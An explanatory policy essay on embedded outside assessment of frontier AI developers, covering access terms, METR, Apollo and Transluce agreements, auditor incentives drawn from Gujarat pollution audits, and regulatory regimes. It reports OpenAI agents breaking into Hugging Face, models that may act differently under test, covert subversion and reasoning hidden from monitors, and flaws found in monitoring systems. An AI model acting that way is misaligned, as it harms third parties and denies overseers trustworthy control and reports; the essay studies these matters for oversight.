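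Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for giving outside assessors employee-like access on site. This means roughly the access that the company's own risk assessors have, or its senior alignment researchers, who try to make models follow their developers' intentions. A developer could instead build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, but they would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change all the time. Assessors on site can also ask the people who built the system about surprising findings. If an incident happens, they already know the systems and have the legal agreements in place.

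The paper sets out seven choices that a developer and an assessor have to make:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; the model's alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, including anything they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse |
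| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer likes, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Agree them all in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
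| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if these fail |

The recommendation about requests may be the most important one. Assessors who can see only what the developer has approved may never learn that something relevant exists. If they can instead see anything relevant unless the developer objects, the developer gives a reason for each objection, which assessors can weigh and perhaps report.

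### Security, secrets and time

Deeper access usually creates more opportunities for theft, but Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding assessors in the company can be safer than giving them remote access. Remote assessors need credentials that work over the internet, and someone who stole them might be able to copy a model's weights or insert a back door. An assessor who works in a locked room on the company's own computer doesn't create that risk.

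Trade secrets are harder to protect. Assessors in an office will overhear conversations unrelated to their work. Some secrets also bear directly on how risky a model is, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that this can lead to arguments and redactions. Precautions under discussion in October 2026 included having company staff watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two AI companies at once.

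Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. American law already bars some senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the job, from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. An AI company's engineers may be able to move straight to a rival, so an assessor under strict rules could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee.

But the precautions can make the assessment worse. An engineer is less likely to admit a worry to an assessor whose escort is in the room. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that assessors also need to keep some test questions from the developer, because it could otherwise train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.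 Assessors will find it difficult to keep those questions secret if they have to work on a laptop that the developer owns and monitors.

The developer has to spend time vetting, equipping and supervising the assessors, although much of this resembles taking on new staff. The burden is probably heavier for the assessors, because few organisations can do this work and anyone they send inside a company is unavailable for other projects. If five developers each hosted a permanent team of six, they would need 30 specialists from a field with only a few dozen organisations.

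### The first embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues say the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR said one of them would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that inside access helps, though nobody tried to find the same flaws from outside for comparison.

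In July and August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate why its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They planned to spend two days there but spent six. They could ask how OpenAI had compiled its records, and they requested a fuller set when the first had gaps. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

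Without access to the model, assessors could read about what the agents did but couldn't run experiments to find out why. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes several such experiments. One would test whether the model knew that OpenAI didn't want it to attack Hugging Face, by telling it that researchers were watching closely and seeing whether it attacked less often. Assessors can't make that comparison from old transcripts alone.

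METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, with one researcher from each organisation. According to Reuters, the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used "never left the premises". The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

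OpenAI received a 61-page report from this pilot, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors weren't allowed to disclose those redactions on their own, so readers couldn't tell whether anything important was missing. METR and Redwood Research said they expected more transparency in future.

Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team broader, employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings,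 but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for assessors, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

### OpenAI's agreements and Altman's promise

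On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi collects the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
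| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader review of monitoring is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

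The assessors will see checkpoints, source code, training data and other material that few outsiders have seen. But this isn't employee-like access by Charnock and colleagues' standard. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. It can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information is unfavourable.

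Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees can tell an assessor what it has missed. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation before the company fired him, thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

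OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The company says the agreements support a different commitment, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which developers agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy that accord, which doesn't appear to require giving assessors the same access as an employee.

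The same assessor can have very different access at different companies. At Anthropic, METR can assess the company's risks, incidents and practices in general. At OpenAI, it can choose what to look for, but only within one training run. OpenAI admits that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that assessors should ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

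The narrowness of OpenAI's agreements is easier to defend if they are a first step. A four-month project on one kind of risk can be done well, and both sides will learn how to work together. But an assessor with a fixed subject won't look for problems elsewhere. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned work in 2027 would come closest, because it would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

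### Access and evidence

Better access might still produce little useful evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and considers how to make the results of outside evaluation useful. An assessor can spend months inside a company without testing anything that would change a reader's mind, and the company could then cite the visit as a sign of safety.

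The Hugging Face investigation shows that assessors can be given far more material than they can check. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used. Three people reading for eight hours on each of the six days, at ten seconds per entry, would have read about 52,000 entries, or 4% of the total. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

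Methods are a further problem. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that demand for embedded evaluation is growing, but it remains unclear what makes an evaluation good. The tools assessors use to inspect agents' records also need evaluating. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests are especially hard to repeat on a company's private infrastructure, which may change within a month.

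This objection doesn't justify giving assessors less access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the settings tested. Embedding assessors helps with this because they can test the systems the company uses. The objection is better read as a reason for assessors to decide what they are trying to establish before they start.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does this. Apollo will test four stated claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work secretly against its developers:

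1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

It will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions that couldn't be assessed.

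An advantage of this design is that everyone can tell in advance what would count against each claim. For example, a training task that rewarded a model for disabling its monitor would count against claim 1, and one confirmed attempt at subversion inside OpenAI would refute claim 3. A statement such as "We had deep access and found no serious problems" is much harder to refute, because nobody knows what the assessor was looking for.

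Showing that the claims are true will be harder than refuting them. Suppose that OpenAI's staff have run ten million sessions with internal agents and that a model attempted subversion in 50 of them. An assessor who reads 3,000 sessions at random has only about a 1.5% chance of finding one of those attempts. Apollo will therefore have to rely on monitors to pick out suspicious sessions. If the monitors catch 80% of attempts, they will flag about 40 of the 50. But if the models can hide their reasoning well enough to fool the monitors, Apollo may find no attempts in the flagged sessions, so claim 3 is only as credible as claim 4.

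The terms of publication limit what outsiders can check. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot, whose readers couldn't know what OpenAI had removed.

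Anthropic says it brings in assessors because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Assessors can examine this material and publish their reasoning without revealing it. The public learns more than the company could safely have disclosed, but has to trust the assessors' skill and honesty wherever evidence is withheld.

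## What do developers and assessors gain or lose by an honest result?

An assessor with excellent access may still have reasons to report that all is well. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where in 1996 the High Court began requiring heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to find out what would happen if factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

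### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The system's existing safeguards limited an audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years running, and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Low prices were a likely reason. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

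The trial covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system for two years:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The factory, at whatever price it could negotiate | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Did anyone re-check the readings? | Not as far as the auditors knew | Yes, a random 20% of them |
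| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year: from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. Late in the trial they also re-measured a sample of the factories still audited under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

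Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it wasn't caused by more honest firms signing up.

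Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and mostly at the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. Those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator later began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which funds impact evaluations and supported the trial.

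The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The general lesson probably applies to AI, since an assessor who hopes for more work from a developer has much the same reason to be lenient. But three differences make the remedy harder to copy.

AI assessments are harder to re-check than the factory audits in the Gujarat trial. Two competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent teams who test the same model may not. GPT-4 Turbo's score on one hacking test, for example, rose from 5% to 71% with better tools. A gap between an AI assessor's result and a re-check might therefore reflect a difference in skill rather than dishonesty. The trial could draw on dozens of firms that all did the same job in two regions of one state, while AI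 has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, with different specialities. Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory, so an honest report had consequences.

### How developers adapt to tests

A developer benefits from a good test result whether or not the result is accurate, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions tests. In 2015 the EPA learned that the company's engineers had written software that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran until the test was over. A fixed test procedure makes results easy to compare but also makes the test easy to recognise.

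*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in *Issues in Science and Technology*, discusses the Volkswagen case. The trap is that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it, as the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy in 1975. Schools that teach to the test are a familiar example. An AI developer could deliberately build a model that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Gasser and his co-authors worry more that a model may learn to do this without anyone intending it, because developers use test results to decide how to train.

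Developers don't have to cheat for this to happen. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally found their way into GPT-4's training data, which made the model's scores on them harder to interpret. Repeated testing can also mislead a developer. Suppose that a test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous models, and that a developer whose model fails makes some changes and tries again until a version passes. If it tries 20 versions, all of them dangerous, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

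1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An overseer who sees only the successful result would think the evidence much stronger than it is. Developers should therefore report how many versions they tested, as well as how the last one did.

Gasser and his co-authors propose three principles for overseers. The first, "reflexive oversight", means regularly asking whether a test still measures what it was meant to. They cite the FDA's rules for medical devices that use AI, under which the manufacturer states in advance how it will change a device and check the changes. The second is to use several measures that constrain one another, because a single score can hide that a gain in one area made another worse. A hiring system, for instance, might need separate measures of accuracy, equal treatment between groups, and stability across different sets of applicants.

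The third principle is to learn from tests that stop working. Warning signs include a sudden rise in near-perfect scores and a widening gap between scores and real results. When these appear, overseers should ask why the test failed before replacing it. The Issues in Science and Technology essay also recommends using evaluators with different incentives and "sunset clauses" that make a benchmark invalid unless someone periodically shows that it still works.

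The essay's claim that every measure will decay is probably too strong, because assessors can keep some of their questions secret and a developer can't aim for a test it has never seen. Sunset clauses also carry a risk, since a developer might face no test if a benchmark expires and nobody has a replacement. An overseer could avoid this by requiring strict safeguards until a valid test was available, which would also give developers a reason to help build one.

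### When a result would stop the developer

Developers that write their own capability thresholds usually also decide whether their models have reached them. Anthropic did both under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. If a model reached a threshold, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic was supposed to add stricter safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a looser one, partly because the old rules discouraged honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare them reached.

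This incentive is most dangerous when the evidence is unclear, because either conclusion is then easy to defend. Anthropic (2026) says its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the studies finish.

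Anthropic didn't always give in to the incentive. In May 2025 it adopted stricter safeguards for some models, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says it did so when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Those safeguards were manageable, but at higher levels the company expected to need protection that it might be unable to build alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". If Anthropic had honestly found that a model had reached that level, it could have had to choose between stopping and breaking its own policy.

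Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He still credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build better safeguards, but he came to think that its requirements for future models put pressure on the company's judgement of risk. He also thinks that Anthropic shouldn't slow down alone if its competitors won't, and that rigid promises can hold a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety.

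Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets nonbinding public goals, grades its own progress towards them, and publishes a risk report every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report. Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who have an incentive to be candid and no major conflicts of interest.

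Anthropic now has less to lose from an honest finding, because the finding no longer commits the company to stop. For the same reason, the finding gives everyone else less protection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

The Gujarat trial suggests that findings can sometimes be honest even when the consequences are strict. Factories there faced severe penalties, yet reports became more accurate because the auditors no longer depended on the factories for work. Anthropic could similarly have kept its strict consequences and let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would have removed the company's temptation to find that it hadn't. It would not have answered Anthropic's other objections, that less careful competitors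 would take the lead and that some of the required safeguards might be impossible.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their spending would remove only part of the temptation, because a developer would still have a reason to avoid any finding that led to a halt.

### Who pays the assessors

Many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on one AI company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several ways this can happen. An assessor may rely on repeat contracts, and its staff may own shares in an AI company where they used to work or hope to work for one later. The paper compares the danger to the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

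Donations have helped fill the gap, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them unpredictable and too small for the amount of testing governments now want. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

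Even an assessor with its own money needs the developer's cooperation. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its six-week project there, although OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing equipment and workspace. But as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The two organisations also haven't settled the details of their 2027 follow-up, and an assessor in this position might soften its criticism to make sure the next project goes ahead.

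Transluce has taken some precautions against this. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI punished a critical report by withholding access, readers would have a good chance of finding out.

Anthropic has taken a different approach with one of its assessors. On September 18, 2026, it announced that evaluators from Accenture, a large consulting firm, would work inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should come from governments or a shared pool in the long term.

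Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt AI, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Accenture's consultants could lose business if its evaluators conclude that Claude is unsafe.

There is a reasonable case for choosing Accenture. Few organisations can assess frontier models, and Accenture can afford to hire and train many more people than a small nonprofit can. It is also big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client. But Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms, and its judgement of Enron was still compromised. Accenture's findings will be easier to trust if assessors who don't have Anthropic as a client can check them.

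### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions for assessors who work inside AI companies:

1. Assessors are independent. No AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with one, and no payment depends on what they find.
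2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Assessors publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies can redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, and only through a time-limited process.
4. Companies can't retaliate against assessors for an unflattering result, and the assessors can rely on their funding to continue.
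5. Assessors get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. Transluce's project at OpenAI meets the condition on payment but not all the others. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and the agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

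The letter allows a company to pay its assessors a flat fee, which is better than a fee that depends on the result, but an assessor may still hope to be hired again. The rule against retaliation would help if a company dismissed an assessor after a critical report, but it would be hard to enforce if the company chose someone else the following year. The Gujarat trial removed this incentive by taking the choice of auditor away from the factory.

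Some signatories run or work for organisations, such as Transluce and METR, that compete for this kind of work, though they signed in a personal capacity. They might gain if the first condition excluded consulting firms. That isn't a reason to reject the condition, which would also limit what their own organisations could accept.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Assessors depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out, and employees have less protection than assessors. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

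OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports an allegation that they shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. In an October 9 statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had uncovered a serious breach of trust. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so.

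The former employees call these explanations a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property.

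Wang's case is different. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

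OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons to keep the details private. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so their safest course is to say very little. In their letter to OpenAI's leaders, the three said their former colleagues were already afraid.

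Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That didn't happen, and METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But employees still can't speak freely to every assessor. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. The rule helps OpenAI protect its secrets, but it also means an employee can't privately tell Apollo about a problem a manager wants to hide.

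Employees can resign and speak publicly instead. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in September and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. An employee who does this loses a job, and the assessors lose someone who could have told them about later problems.

### Changing the incentives

The main remedies affect different people, and each leaves some problems unsolved:

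| Remedy | Incentive it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The assessor no longer relies on one developer for its income | Developers can refuse access, or stop paying into a voluntary pool |
| Random assignment | The assessor can't win work by being lenient | There may be too few assessors with the right skills |
| Re-checks | A biased or careless assessor risks exposure | Honest differences in skill can look like bias |
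| Publication rights | The developer can't easily bury a bad result | Redactions may hide the evidence, and developers that test thoroughly may look worse than others |
| Protection for staff | An employee can be candid without risking a job | Employees may not trust the protection, especially if the rules are vague |

In Koivula and Tlaie's version of pooled funding, large AI companies would pay a small share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. That would have been about $10–50 million per company when they wrote. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its project with Accenture, so companies could evidently afford a much larger fund.

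Pooling the money isn't enough if developers still choose their assessors, because assessors known for leniency would still get work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform similarly supported one another. Higher pay without re-checks would have left auditors free to take bribes, and random assignment wouldn't have helped if the fee had been too low to cover the measurements.

A simple calculation shows why re-checks and random assignment work well together. Suppose that a lenient report brings an assessor future work worth B, that re-checkers examine a share q of reports, that they recognise a lenient one with probability d, and that an assessor they catch loses L. An assessor who cares only about money will be honest if

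q × d × L > B

If 20% of reports are re-checked, as in Gujarat, and re-checkers recognise every lenient report they see, the loss from being caught has to be more than five times the gain from leniency to deter it. If they recognise only half, which may be optimistic for AI, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. Random assignment makes the gain much smaller, because leniency no longer helps an assessor win the next job, so even a modest penalty may be enough.

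Overseers could also test the assessors directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, an overseer could give an assessor a model that researchers had trained to hide a dangerous capability. If the assessor found nothing, the overseer could trust its reassuring results less, whether the cause was bias or lack of skill. Unlike in an ordinary re-check, the overseer would already know the right answer. The test would work only if assessors couldn't tell the planted model from a real one.

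Publication rights and staff protection don't require a central fund or many assessors, so developers could adopt them immediately. A company could state in writing what employees may tell assessors, promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits, and let an independent person hear disputes. Clear limits would also protect the company's secrets, because employees would know what not to share.

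When Gujarat's regulator introduced its reforms, it wrote to each factory to tell it which rules now applied. AI developers mostly negotiate their own terms. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to accept outside assessors.

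## Who can act on a finding, and what can they do?

A developer can act on any finding about its own model, as Anthropic did when it limited the release of Mythos Preview, but outsiders usually can't. The assessors who worked inside AI companies in 2026 could publish some of their findings or take them to a board, but they couldn't hold back a model, because that requires legal power over the developer.

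The main regimes, as they stood in December 2026, compare as follows:

| Regime | Who tests? | Who sees the result? | Who can delay or stop a model? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Government agencies | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | The developer | None |
| US export controls (used in June 2026) | Nobody has to | Officials | The Commerce Department | Fines and prison |
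| White House accord (voluntary) | The company and an outside auditor | The company's board | The developer | None |
| EU AI Act (enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026) | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | The AI Office | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer; Illinois also requires outside audits | The public sees safety frameworks; officials receive incident reports | The developer | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
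| FRONTIER Act (a bill in the US Congress) | The developer and a licensed private verifier | The verifier, and the Commerce Department in an emergency | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | $10 million per violation per day |
| Britain's AISI | AISI | The government and the developer, plus the public when AISI publishes | The developer | None |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three main parts:

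1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
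3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order gives officials no way to stop a release, whatever they find in the 30 days. By its terms, this part of the order also cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A developer can refuse access but can't prevent the designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency could test a released model without its developer's help, but testing an unreleased one generally requires cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

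Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty days is about 20 working days, about as long as the longer outside tests OpenAI has described. That may be enough for a hacking benchmark but would be far too short for a laboratory trial with novices.

The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The White House still hadn't published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News (2026), or by October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

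### The case for the order and the case against it

The administration defends the voluntary system by saying that America leads in AI because the government refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also acknowledges in the order that advanced models raise new national security problems. Early access lets officials prepare for a new model without making its developer wait for a permit. For example, the order creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate fixes for software flaws. A month's warning would help with that work even if nobody could delay the model's release.

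The administration also faced a legal obstacle to requiring approval of models. Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that would allow this. Without one, the administration would have needed a new law from Congress, and courts would probably have blocked a permit system created by the president alone.

Secrecy is also partly defensible, because it keeps test questions out of training data and keeps a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills from attackers. But neither reason justifies hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and leave records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine.

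When the order was still a proposal, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight. This seems true of the order Trump signed. Officials can learn about a model and compare it with a threshold, but the order doesn't let them require a change. A developer could release a covered model against the advice of every agency involved without violating the order.

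The review still has some value. A developer may listen to the NSA because it doesn't want its model to cause a disaster, or because it sells to the government. It may also worry about officials' other powers, one of which they used ten days after the order.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mythos 5 was the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, which was open to the public. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities quickly, so it turned off the models for everyone.

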